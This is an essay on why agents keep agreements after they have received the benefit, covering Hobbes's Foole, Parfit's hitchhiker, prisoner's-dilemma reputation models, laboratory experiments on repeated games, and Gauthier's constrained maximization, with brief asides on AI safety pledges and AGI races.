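# Precommitment and policy-level arguments for keeping promises and agreements

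## The problem: why keep an agreement after getting its benefit

Philosophers and game theorists have long asked why anyone should keep an agreement after getting what they wanted out of it. One family of answers holds that a person, company or state does better, by its own standards, as the kind of agent that keeps agreements, even when a particular breach, considered alone, would benefit it. Writers give different reasons for this. Some point to reputation, some to character that other people can read, and others to choosing a general rule over a single act, or to promising as a shared practice. The question also matters in practice, since AI companies publish safety pledges that usually have no contract behind them.

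The problem arises when one side of an exchange performs before the other. Suppose a carpenter agrees to rebuild an electrician's porch in May, and the electrician agrees to rewire the carpenter's house in October. Both would be better off with both jobs done than with neither. But by October the electrician already has the porch, and spending a week rewiring the house won't improve it. If the electrician cares only about what happens from then on, and the decision affects nothing else, there is no reason to do the work. The carpenter can foresee this in April, so the deal may never happen.

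### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes an agreement in which one party delivers first and trusts the other to perform later. He calls this a covenant, and the later performance "keeping of promise". Whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will perform, he says, because "the bonds of words are too weak" to hold back ambition, avarice and anger. He thought only two things could strengthen those bonds, fear of the consequences of breaking one's word and pride in appearing not to need to break it. Hobbes considered such pride too rare to count on, so he relied on fear and wanted a state with the power to punish.

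In the next chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes takes up an objector he calls the Foole. The Foole grants that covenants exist and that breaking them can fairly be called injustice. But he doubts that injustice always goes against reason, if reason means each person's pursuit of their own good. His doubt is strongest where the prize, such as a kingdom, would put the winner beyond the reach of other people's blame and power.

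Hobbes replies by setting aside promises where neither side has any security, since he does not count those as covenants. That leaves cases where a power can compel performance and cases where the other party has already performed, which is the electrician's position in October. He then argues that an act that foreseeably tends to ruin a man does not become wise because some accident turns it to his benefit. Breaking a covenant tends to ruin a man because nobody survives a state of war without allies. If he declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies, he can join them or stay among them only through their mistake, which he cannot count on. A rebel cannot reasonably expect to win the kingdom, and by winning it he would teach others to take it from him in the same way.

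Hobbes's reply to the Fool is weak where it relies on the word "declares", because most cheats keep quiet. In *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, Gregory Robson (2015) separates the overt Fool, who announces his willingness to break covenants, from the covert one, and argues that only the covert one is worth much attention. He thinks the most compelling objection to Hobbes comes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who argues that breaking a covenant is rational if the chance of discovery is small enough and the gain large enough. A breach that gains G and carries a probability q of losing L is worthwhile in expectation whenever G is greater than q times L, and for any finite L this holds if q is small enough.

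Robson argues that Hobbes meant to condemn a *policy* of breaking covenants whenever it seems advantageous. The risk of discovery accumulates over a lifetime, so someone who runs a 5% risk twenty times has about a 64% chance of being found out at least once. This helps less than it seems to, because a series of good bets is still worth taking, and the Foole goes wrong only if he has misjudged q or L. Robson therefore adds harms that do not depend on getting caught, such as guilt and a bleak view of everyone else's honesty. He concedes that a man with three months to live might sensibly cheat. His defence covers more people than Hobbes's did, but it relies on facts about human psychology that need not apply to a company or a government.

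### The hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which someone who intends to break a promise cannot hide it. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver is a stranger, and the man offers a large reward for a lift home. He has no money on him, so he can only promise to pay on arrival. He is transparent, in that a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. The driver can see this too and refuses, and the man spends the night in the desert.

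The man never picks an act that is worse for him than another act open to him, yet he ends up worse off than a trustworthy man would. Parfit attributes this to the man's disposition. He thinks the man cannot get the lift by simply deciding to keep the promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

People who come to the case through writing on AI alignment usually meet a harsher version, quoted in the AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*. The traveller is dying of thirst, and the driver, who is perfectly selfish and expert at reading faces, wants $100 from a cash machine in town for the ride. Defenders of functional decision theory, the view that one should choose as if deciding what one's decision procedure outputs wherever it is run or predicted, conclude that the rescued traveller should pay.

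### The prisoner's dilemma

If the carpenter and the electrician have to choose at the same time, without knowing what the other will do, their exchange is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known puzzle in game theory. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by four payoffs, which are the temptation to exploit a cooperator (T), the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the sucker's payoff (S), with T > R > P > S. In the carpenter and electrician's exchange, T is 1, R is 2/3, P is 1/3 and S is 0.

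| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you 2/3, other 2/3 | you 0, other 1 |
| **You defect** | you 1, other 0 | you 1/3, other 1/3 |

The porch and wiring example gives these numbers. Suppose each tradesman starts at 1/3, loses 1/3 by doing a job, and gains 2/3 by receiving one. If both do their jobs, each ends at 1/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 2/3. If one receives a job and does nothing in return, he ends at 1 and the other at 0.

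If the other side cooperates, you get 1 by defecting and 2/3 by cooperating. If the other side defects, you get 1/3 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates. It is also better when you are unsure what the other side will do. If they cooperate with probability p, cooperating yields 2p/3 on average and defecting yields 1/3 + 2p/3, which is 1/3 more for any p. Each player only needs to know their own payoffs to reason this way. Both then defect, and each gets half of what they would have gotten if both had cooperated.

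Letting the players promise beforehand to cooperate does not help. A bare promise does not change the payoffs, so two players who reason this way will promise and then defect. Having them move in turn does not help either. The second player, having already received the benefit, gets 1 by defecting and 2/3 by cooperating, and so defects. The first player foresees this and also defects, because cooperating would yield 0 and defecting yields 1/3.

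### Judging acts and judging policies

All of these verdicts come from act-level evaluation, which judges a single choice by its own consequences. Policy-level evaluation judges the general rule behind the choice, and it can give a different verdict. Suppose other people cooperate with probability k when they deal with someone whose rule is to cooperate, and with probability b when they deal with someone whose rule is to defect. The cooperator averages 2k/3 and the defector 1/3 + 2b/3, so the cooperator does better whenever k − b is more than 1/2. If other people can read faces perfectly, k is 1 and b is 0, and the cooperator gets 2/3 against the defector's 1/3. If nobody can tell the two apart, k equals b and the defector is ahead by 1/3. Most of the dispute about keeping agreements is over what could keep k far enough above b, and whether an agent who already has the benefit should still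 care about that difference.

A *promise* gives someone an assurance but doesn't restrict what the promiser can do later. An electrician who promises to do a week's rewiring for a carpenter in October can still stay at home when October comes. A *precommitment* removes or penalizes a later option. The electrician might leave a deposit with a neighbour, who will give it to the carpenter if the rewiring isn't done by the end of October. If losing the deposit would hurt more than doing the work, even a wholly selfish electrician will turn up, and the carpenter need not trust the electrician's character. Frank Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, reads Hobbes as making a similar claim, though not fully worked out, that it is sometimes prudent to prevent oneself from being fully prudent later.

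A *disposition* is a settled tendency to make a certain kind of choice in a certain kind of situation. Hobbes relies on the idea when he says that a righteous man does not lose that title by one or a few unjust actions. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a choice to every situation the agent might face, including situations that never arise. People can adopt a policy without having the disposition to follow it, as often happens with New Year's resolutions.

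Parfit accepts that it would be rational for the hitchhiker to make himself trustworthy, but denies that this makes paying rational. On the self-interest theory he is examining, the man should acquire the disposition if he can, but he will act irrationally when it later leads him to pay, even though having it benefits him greatly. David Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, holds instead that complying is itself rational for someone with the right disposition. Stephen Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, argues that they disagree because they start from different places. Parfit begins with an aim and measures acts and dispositions against it separately, so the two verdicts need not match. Gauthier treats what a fully rational person would be disposed to do as evidence of which acts are rational. Darwall seems right that no further example would settle this, since Parfit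 and Gauthier can each describe the hitchhiker correctly in their own terms.

### Agents who are not selfish

This problem can also arise for people who aren't egoists, because the four payoffs need not measure self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members of a group who rationally pursue *any* goals may all have less success than if they had not done so. The problem depends on their goals being different.

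Two charities, one that fights malaria and one that campaigns against factory farming, can face the same problem. Neither director wants anything for herself, and each sincerely thinks her own cause does far more good. The malaria charity has a brilliant accountant and the animal charity a brilliant lobbyist. Each would benefit more from the other's specialist than from its own, so they agree to swap for a month. Each director ranks the outcomes as the tradesmen did, from best to worst: getting the other's specialist while keeping her own, swapping, not swapping, and lending her specialist without getting one in return. Defection dominates again, although the payoffs are now measured in lives or animals. The temptation to break the agreement may even be stronger than it is for an egoist, because each director can tell herself that lives would be lost if she kept it.

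The problem disappears if the directors agree completely about what does the most good. They would then put the same value on every outcome, including the one where the first cheats the second, so T and S would be equal and the order T > R > P > S could not hold. Two people who both want to do the most good but disagree about which project does it still face the payoffs in the table.

The question is especially hard for people who work on AI risk and weigh consequences, because the gain G in Kavka's condition has no obvious limit. However much harm a broken promise does, someone can describe the breach as slightly lowering the chance of human extinction, which seems to outweigh a lost partner or an angry employee. A reader commenting under Richard Chappell's *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* (2022) expected lots of careful utilitarians to endorse stealing money to fund AI safety research.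 *Effective Altruism and Utilitarianism*, an essay on the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, warns of "ready-made rationalisations" for people who see their ends as overwhelmingly important. Hobbes answered a religious form of the argument, that breaking faith might earn eternal happiness, by saying that people had no knowledge of such a reward, only a belief based on what other men said. The evidence about AI is much better than that, but the claim that a particular breach will help is often little more than a guess. The cause also depends on trust, so higher stakes increase the harm from a breach as well as the gain.

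### Naive and sophisticated consequentialism

Consequentialism is the view that an act's rightness depends on how good its results are. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, measures results by well-being. A naive consequentialist chooses each act by its visible expected results, and so breaks a promise whenever the immediate effects of breaking it look good on balance. A sophisticated consequentialist also counts effects on trust, the chance of having miscalculated and the value of keeping to a rule. The EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* also gives the terms a stricter meaning, which concerns motives. In this sense, the naive view is that an agent should always be motivated to perform the act consequentialism requires, and the sophisticated view is that she should adopt whichever motives will in fact lead her to perform it.

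Chappell, who prefers the word "prudent", compares the naive utilitarian to an archer who ignores the wind. He cites six reasons from the philosopher J. L. Mackie for distrusting case-by-case calculation, including missing information, judgment biased by self-interest, and the danger that others will misuse a justified exception as a precedent. Chappell concludes that a rough calculation in favour of violating someone's rights is mostly evidence of a mistake in the calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that one temptation in a thousand is a genuine exception, and that a careful person recognizes it but also wrongly sees an exception in 2% of the other cases. That person will see about twenty false exceptions for every true one, so a calculation that favours breaking the agreement will be wrong about 95% of the time.

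This is a strong reason for keeping most promises, but as Chappell himself insists, it is still act-level reasoning. The agent has the same aim and only pursues it more skillfully. The argument doesn't apply when the agent can reliably calculate the consequences. The hitchhiker, safe at home, knows that paying will cost him money, and if nobody will ever find out that he didn't pay, there may be no trust left to protect. Chappell sets far-fetched hypotheticals aside as irrelevant to practical life. Paul Christiano's *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013) instead changes the theory, so that it recommends whichever act would have the best consequences if the theory were to recommend it. Had the theory recommended betraying a friend's confidence, the friend would not have confided, so it recommends keeping the secret. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker pays. The drawback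 is that the agent must count the friend's not confiding as a reason against betrayal, while knowing that the friend has already confided.

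## Reputation and repeated dealings

So far, the example of the carpenter and the electrician has assumed that they have no dealings after October. Most trading partners expect to meet again, so one who breaks an agreement stands to lose later trades. If the two plan to swap jobs every year, an electrician who stays at home this October will need someone else to mend his porch next May. Hobbes made a similar point when he warned that a known cheat loses his allies. Game theorists have worked out how much future trade it takes to make a selfish person keep his word.

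### What a breach costs

Suppose both men follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each cooperates until the other breaks an agreement and then never cooperates with him again. How much this worries the electrician depends on his discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much he values the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ at 0.9, a porch next year is worth 0.9 of a porch now, and a porch the year after is worth 0.81. δ can represent impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. The mathematics is nearly the same either way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. An electrician who values next year's trade at 95% of this year's and sees an 80% chance that both men will still be in town has a δ of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

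If he keeps every agreement he gets R in each round, and the sum R + δR + δ²R + … comes to R/(1−δ). If he cheats now he gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1−δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the tradesmen's payoffs, the threshold is (1/3)/(2/3), or 1/2. Cheating gains the electrician 1/3 now and costs him 1/3 in every later round, so he will keep cooperating only if the later rounds together count for at least as much as the present one. If δ is below 1/2, no other punishment would work either, because refusing to cooperate is the worst thing the carpenter can do to him. The threat is also believable, because once each man expects the other to defect, defecting is the best that either can do.

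### Breaches that may stay secret

The carpenter will certainly notice that nobody has rewired his house. But if the electrician's future trade is with other people in town, what matters is whether they hear about it and believe it. Let m be the probability that a breach becomes public, and suppose that after a secret breach everything goes on as before. The electrician then gains T−R for certain, and loses R−P in every later round with probability m. Keeping the agreement pays when

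m·δ/(1−δ) ≥ (T−R)/(R−P).

For the tradesmen the right-hand side is 1.

| Discount factor δ | Weight of all later rounds, in present rounds | Lowest m that deters a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A one-in-nine chance of exposure is enough to keep a patient electrician honest, but one with a δ of 0.6 needs a two-in-three chance. The break-even m is the same for an electrician who plans to cheat every year until he is caught. Robson's point that the risk of discovery builds up over a lifetime doesn't strengthen the case for honesty here, because the gains from cheating build up at the same rate.

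This makes information the main thing a community can change. Wolitzky (2022) surveys theoretical models in *Cooperation in Large Societies* and stresses that how much cooperation a large group can sustain depends partly on what its members can find out. A breach can also lead to losses in other relationships. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, describes experiments in which people pay into a common fund that the experimenter doubles and shares out equally. Contributions usually collapse after several rounds, but they held up when the experimenters alternated these rounds with another game in which players needed a good reputation.

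Information can also be wrong. Grim trigger ends a good partnership for ever if the electrician was in hospital that October and the carpenter didn't know. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, is milder, but if both players use it, one error sets off a long run of alternating retaliation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even a tiny error rate lowers two such players' long-run average to (R+P+S+T)/4, which for the tradesmen is 1/2 instead of 2/3. The usual remedy is to forgive some breaches. Under a formula that the encyclopedia credits to Molander, a player with these payoffs can forgive up to half of them before others gain by exploiting him.

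### When everyone knows the last round

All of this assumes that there might always be another round. Suppose instead that both men will retire after exactly ten swaps. In the tenth, nothing they do can affect later trade, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the ninth, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning carries back to the first swap. Game theorists call this unravelling, or backward induction. Each man gets 1/3 from each of the ten swaps when he could have had 2/3.

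The last date need not even be exact. Kavka noticed that the argument seems to work whenever everyone knows some upper limit on the number of rounds, and there is always a limit, if only because people die. The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that this settles much about real life. A shopkeeper and his customer know that they won't still be trading in a thousand years, but to start the backward reasoning they need to agree on the particular day when the future stops being worth protecting, and each needs to know that the other has picked the same day. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Abraham Neyman proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is already enough to make cooperation possible. (Common knowledge means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.)

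Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the known last round but made one player slightly unsure what sort of person he is dealing with. Suppose the carpenter thinks there is a small probability q that the electrician can only play tit-for-tat. In fact the electrician is selfish. If he ever refuses a job that the carpenter has earned, he reveals this, and both defect from then on. With many rounds left, he does better by imitating a tit-for-tat player. The carpenter gains by cooperating too, and would do so even if he privately knew the electrician was selfish, as long as the electrician wasn't sure that he knew.

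Their proof gives a number for "many rounds". With the tradesmen's payoffs, the selfish electrician is certain to keep up the imitation whenever more than 8/q + 2 rounds remain. If q is 10%, that means 82 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 he behaves like an honest man for at least the first 918. The maximum number of rounds with any defection depends on q and the payoffs, not on the length of the game. For two tradesmen who swap jobs once a year, a guarantee that holds only while more than 82 rounds remain is useless, though Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose and cooperation should often last much closer to the end.

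The result also depends on the kind of doubt. If the carpenter suspects that the electrician enjoys mutual cooperation, but the electrician has no such suspicion about the carpenter, the only outcome is still defection throughout. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation becomes possible but is not guaranteed. So concern for his reputation can lead a selfish person to cooperate for most of a long relationship, provided that other people think he might not be selfish.

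### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the condition on δ directly. They pay people to play a prisoner's dilemma, and after every round a random draw with known odds decides whether the same pair plays another. The probability of continuing serves as the discount factor. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled raw data from 15 papers that used this design or a one-shot version, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Most participants played many games with changing partners, so they had time to learn.

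The theory is right about when cooperation fails. Where δ was below the threshold, 34% of participants cooperated in the opening round of their first game, but only 14% did so by their seventh. Where δ was above it, the figures were 51% and 49%, so about half of the players still opened by defecting even though grim trigger could have supported cooperation. This is unsurprising because the formula assumes that the other side will cooperate until somebody cheats, and a player who doubts that risks cooperating with someone who defects. With the tradesmen's payoffs and a δ of 0.6, cooperating is worthwhile only if he is at least 67% sure that he faces a grim-trigger player and not someone who always defects.

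Dal Bó and Fréchette separated out the games in which cooperating is the better bet against an opponent who is equally likely to follow either strategy. For the tradesmen, this requires a δ of 2/3 or more. By the fifteenth game, 63% of players opened by cooperating in these games, compared with 20% in the others. In one experiment with payoffs in the tradesmen's proportions and a continuation probability of 3/4, the estimated mix of strategies was 40% tit-for-tat, 21% grim trigger, 30% constant defection and 9% suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens by defecting. Only 22 people took part, so the exact shares are unreliable, but nearly a third never cooperated even though δ was well above 1/2.

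Players also adjust to noise much as the theory of forgiveness suggests they should. In another experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, the experimenters sometimes reversed a player's choice, usually with probability 1/8, and showed both players only the resulting moves. The share of participants who used forgiving or patient strategies rose from 47% to 74%, and cooperation did not fall.

Cooperation in games with a known last round unravels, but slowly. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five experiments with 340 participants and added one of their own. People learn to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on, and with experience they move that round earlier, but no ordinary laboratory session lasts long enough for the process to finish. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators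 stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore had 94 people play online on 20 consecutive weekdays, for up to 400 games of ten rounds each. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1, which have the same proportions as the tradesmen's. First defections moved earlier for about a week and then stopped moving, seemingly because 36 of the 94 players almost never defected first. Those 36 earned less than the others on every day after the first, and said in an exit survey that they had meant to resist the temptation.

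These players resemble the creature of habit in the 1982 model, and their presence made it worthwhile for the selfish majority to cooperate for most of each game. Andreoni and Miller tested that model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and also found that it predicted play well. But the stakes were small. Mao and colleagues paid an average of about $107 for a month of sessions, and someone who could win a kingdom or a company may behave differently.

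### One temptation larger than the future

Suppose the carpenter gives the electrician his keys, and there is a box of gold in the attic. If δ is 0.9 and exposure is certain, an electrician who stole the gold would lose all future trade, which is worth nine times 1/3, or 3. The theft is still worthwhile if the gold is worth more than that. Better monitoring can't change this, because m is already at its maximum of 1. The loss L in Kavka's condition can't exceed the value of everything the other side could withhold, but the gain may have no limit.

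A large temptation can also undermine cooperation before it arrives. If both men know that the gold will turn up in the fifth year and that the electrician will take it, then the fifth year is their last round, and cooperation breaks down in the first four years too.

Someone who thinks that advanced AI will soon settle everything is in this position, because the final round and an enormous prize arrive together. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual work. Fishing states and carbon emitters deal with one another for decades and can watch the damage from defection accumulate, so cooperation gets easier with time. With AGI, the post argues, repeated interaction is absent or too slow to help, leaving "a permanent Prisoner's Dilemma with a defection prize unlike anything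 we've faced". The Foole's example of a kingdom had the same structure, since whoever holds the kingdom no longer needs allies.

Formal models give this some support. A RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race between the United States and China and finds that adding repeated play makes the rivalry less stable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which the final prize far outweighs the payoffs from ordinary dealings. Two players who always choose safe development can expect 59 points each, 50 of which are their half of the final prize. Two who always choose unsafe development can expect 68 points each times their chance of avoiding disaster. Both therefore prefer mutual safety only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%.

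The claim about the final round is weaker than it looks, because someone can think a deal is probably the last and still do better by keeping it. An electrician with a δ of 0.9 who is 80% sure that this is the last swap still has a 20% chance of nine further rounds' worth of trade, which outweighs the gain from one breach. If exposure is certain, he would have to be about 89% sure of the end before an ordinary breach was worthwhile. Frequent dealings also deter cheating. Suppose two laboratories think there is a 50% chance each year that their dealings will end. If they exchange something once a year, δ is 0.5 and only certain exposure deters cheating. If they split the exchange into monthly steps, δ per step is about 0.94 and a 6% chance of exposure is enough, as long as any exposure comes before the next month's step.

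Both calculations take the size of the prize as given. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that racing is the dominant strategy. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too, that its benefits may be smaller than its advocates think, and that it makes rivals more likely to race. In effect, the paper argues that T is lower than it appears. A government or company convinced that T was below R would have no reason to break an agreement to go slowly as long as the others kept it.

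*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that mutual verification slows a race while the technology is under development but adds instability in the endgame, when one side can break out. It proposes reducing the gain from going first through liability for unsafe deployment and an advance agreement to share the winnings. I expect these measures to matter more than reputation in the last months of a race, though the winner would still have to keep the promise to share.

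### Being honest and being seen to be honest

Within these limits, reputation gives even a completely selfish person a reason to keep agreements that future partners will hear about, when the gain from a breach is small compared with the value of the relationship. Someone who wants to be trusted further can make himself easier to inspect, or split a large delivery into smaller ones. But reputation only gives people a reason to be seen keeping their word. That reason disappears where m is close to zero, and an agent with no other motive will hide breaches rather than avoid them whenever hiding is easier.

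If players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain honesty, but it can also sustain almost any other pattern of behaviour, including defection by everyone for ever. Kreps and colleagues first developed their method to model a chain store that builds a reputation for carrying out threats by fighting early competitors so that later ones will stay away.

Reputation may explain why people keep promises even when their reputation isn't at stake. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this is why humans evolved feelings about honouring a deal after the other side has done its part. The benefits of a good reputation lie far in the future, it argues, and natural selection had trouble finding genes for keeping only the deals that affect reputation, so a general sense of honour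 was easier to evolve. On this account, the hitchhiker who pays in town follows an instinct that benefited his ancestors on average, but that doesn't show that paying benefits him now.

Cooperating lowered the earnings of the 36 steady cooperators in Mao and colleagues' experiment because the software paired them with strangers at random. When two of them played each other, they earned 50 points each in a ten-round game, while two players who both planned to defect only in the final round earned 48 each. If the steady cooperators had been able to recognize one another and refuse to play anyone else, they would have earned more than the other players.

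## Gauthier's constrained maximization

Reputation gives the electrician no reason to do the wiring if nobody will find out that he didn't, or if he will never trade again. David Gauthier tried to supply a reason without assuming that the electrician is kind or honest. In chapter 6 of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximizer* always chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. A *constrained maximizer* keeps mutually beneficial agreements with those she expects to keep them too, and otherwise maximizes. Gauthier argues that the constrained maximizer ends up with more of what she wants, and concludes that it is rational for her to keep an agreement even when breaking it would get her more.

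### Why others refuse to deal with a straightforward maximizer

Suppose people are transparent, so that everyone can see whether someone is a constrained or a straightforward maximizer. (Gauthier also argued from the weaker premise that people can tell with better than chance accuracy, though not perfectly.) When two constrained maximizers meet, both cooperate, and with the tradesmen's payoffs each gets 2/3. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she sees that he would cheat her, so she defects too, and each gets 1/3. Nobody gets the payoff of 1 for exploiting a cooperator, because nobody cooperates with a person who would exploit them.

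| Your payoff | Partner is constrained | Partner is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **You are constrained** | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **You are straightforward** | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If a share r of the people she meets are constrained maximizers, a constrained maximizer averages 1/3 + r/3, while a straightforward maximizer averages 1/3. The constrained maximizer therefore does better unless r is zero, in which case they do equally well. She cooperates only where the arrangement would be close to fair and efficient if everyone followed it, and where she expects to gain from it.

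Gauthier considers an argument against constrained maximization. Let p be the chance that your partner cooperates. A straightforward maximizer then gets p + (1−p)/3 on average and a constrained one gets 2p/3 + (1−p)/3, so the straightforward maximizer is ahead by p/3. Gauthier replies that p isn't the same for both. Among transparent people, p is zero for the straightforward maximizer because his partners can see his disposition before they decide. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, says that the constrained maximizer benefits from the opportunities she gets and not from the choices she makes.

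This works less neatly for groups than for pairs. Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (1993) describes a three-person prisoner's dilemma in which Row and Column are constrained and Level is not. Row gets 3 if he and Column cooperate while Level defects, and 2 if all three defect, so he cooperates and Level benefits without contributing. Gauthier had claimed that cooperative arrangements collapse if they fail to exclude straightforward maximizers, but the example shows that they need not. Row, unlike Level, still has a reason to be constrained, since Column would stop cooperating if Row did.

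### How this differs from reputation

On Gauthier's account, an electrician who would cheat loses out before he has the chance to do so. The carpenter sees in April that the electrician would cheat in October, so he never builds the porch. A bad reputation would hurt the electrician after he cheated, but this earlier loss doesn't depend on whether anyone would hear about the breach.

McClennen notes that straightforward and constrained maximizers may both play tit-for-tat through a long series of dealings, but only a constrained maximizer will cooperate in the final round, if she expects her partner to be constrained too. Backward induction therefore never starts between two constrained maximizers who expect this of each other.

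Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts his version of the swap from Hume. Two farmers could help each other with the harvest. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he has no particular feeling for his neighbour, so neither reputation nor affection gives him a reason to return the help.

The constrained maximizer also differs from a straightforward maximizer who has found a cleverer way to get the most for himself. McClennen imagines a prisoner's dilemma in which each player may revise his choice after seeing the other's, and a referee carries out the choices only once neither wants to change. Even a straightforward maximizer would cooperate in that game, because nobody can defect alone. The electrician in October has no such referee, and he gives up 1/3 that he could have kept.

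### From having a disposition to acting on it

Parfit agreed that it can be rational to become trustworthy. Gauthier needs the further claim that if a disposition is rational, the choices it produces are rational too, which Darwall calls the Inheritance Principle. Gauthier counts a disposition as rational if someone who has it can expect his choices to bring him at least as much utility as he would get with any other disposition. Constrained maximization meets that condition among transparent people, so by the Inheritance Principle the electrician acts rationally when he does the wiring, although he would be better off at home.

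In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit tests the principle on a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he unlocks his safe. If the man gives in, the robber may kill them all anyway to avoid being caught. The man has a drug that will make him insane for a short time. If he takes it, threats won't work on him and he won't be able to call the police, so the robber's best move is to leave. Taking the drug is clearly rational, but while it lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

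Gauthier replied that the mad acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then changes the case so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, but it still comes from a disposition that is good for the man to have, so it is rational on Gauthier's principle. Parfit points out that even Hume, who required very little for an action to be rational, required people to be trying to achieve their aims.

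Darwall suggests that Gauthier could apply the principle only to dispositions to follow some recognizable rule of conduct, which a drugged man isn't doing. Gauthier instead accepted that the acts were rational, and it isn't clear that the restriction would have been enough. One critic imagines an eccentric who offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You press it, and within that time your roommate solves her jigsaw puzzle and shouts the word. The rule is clear, and pressing the button was well worth it, but there seems to be no reason to pull out your hair if you can help it.

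### Three versions of the principle

The robber case depends on a disposition that is useful only for a while. Parfit thinks such dispositions make Gauthier's principle hard even to state, and he considers three versions. It is rational to act on a disposition if

- (A) we acquired it because we reasonably believed that doing so would make our lives go better;
- (B) we have reason to believe that acquiring it did make our lives go better;
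- (C) we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now.

Suppose the electrician made himself trustworthy in April. On (A), he should do the wiring in October. But on (A) people should also keep acting on a disposition that has turned out to be disastrous, such as a habit of ignoring threats when the next threat is real and ignoring it will kill them. Gauthier once accepted this but later moved to (B), which allows people to disregard a disposition that has done them more harm than good. Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats once saved a man's life. Acquiring the habit made his life go better, even though it is about to kill him, so on (B) he should still ignore the threat.

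(C) deals with both problems, because a habit that is about to kill you no longer benefits you. But (C) supports the electrician keeping his promise in October only if being trustworthy benefits him then. He already has the porch, so it doesn't, unless he is negotiating another deal at the same time with someone who can tell whether he is trustworthy. If he could become selfish for a week and then go back to being trustworthy, (C) would favour that. So (C) handles the bad cases but no longer supports keeping promises.

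Gauthier might reply that a trustworthy person can't stop being trustworthy for a week, and that it makes no sense to call an act irrational when the agent could not have done otherwise. Parfit answers that the strength of a disposition may excuse an act but can't make it rational. If the man on the point of death can't bring himself to give in to the threat, that inability doesn't make his refusal rational.

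MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, makes a similar objection by asking what a disposition is. It might be a mechanism, such as a deep habit or a compulsion planted by a hypnotist, that makes the electrician cooperate whatever he wants in October. In that case he has arranged in advance to act irrationally. Or it might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh the 1/3. Then he does the wiring freely and rationally, but he isn't constraining himself, since it's what he most wants to do. MacIntosh prefers this second reading. It makes sense of the electrician's behaviour, but it changes the payoffs, so he is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

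Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, gives the best short reply to the claim that one should drop the disposition once it has brought its benefit. He argues in terms of policies rather than dispositions. If a policy is the best one for a certain situation, he thinks it is perverse to say that it becomes wrong merely because the situation arises. The electrician knew in April that he would already have the porch when October came, whereas the man who trained himself to ignore threats has learned something new, that his training didn't stop this threat.

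### Kagan's dilemma

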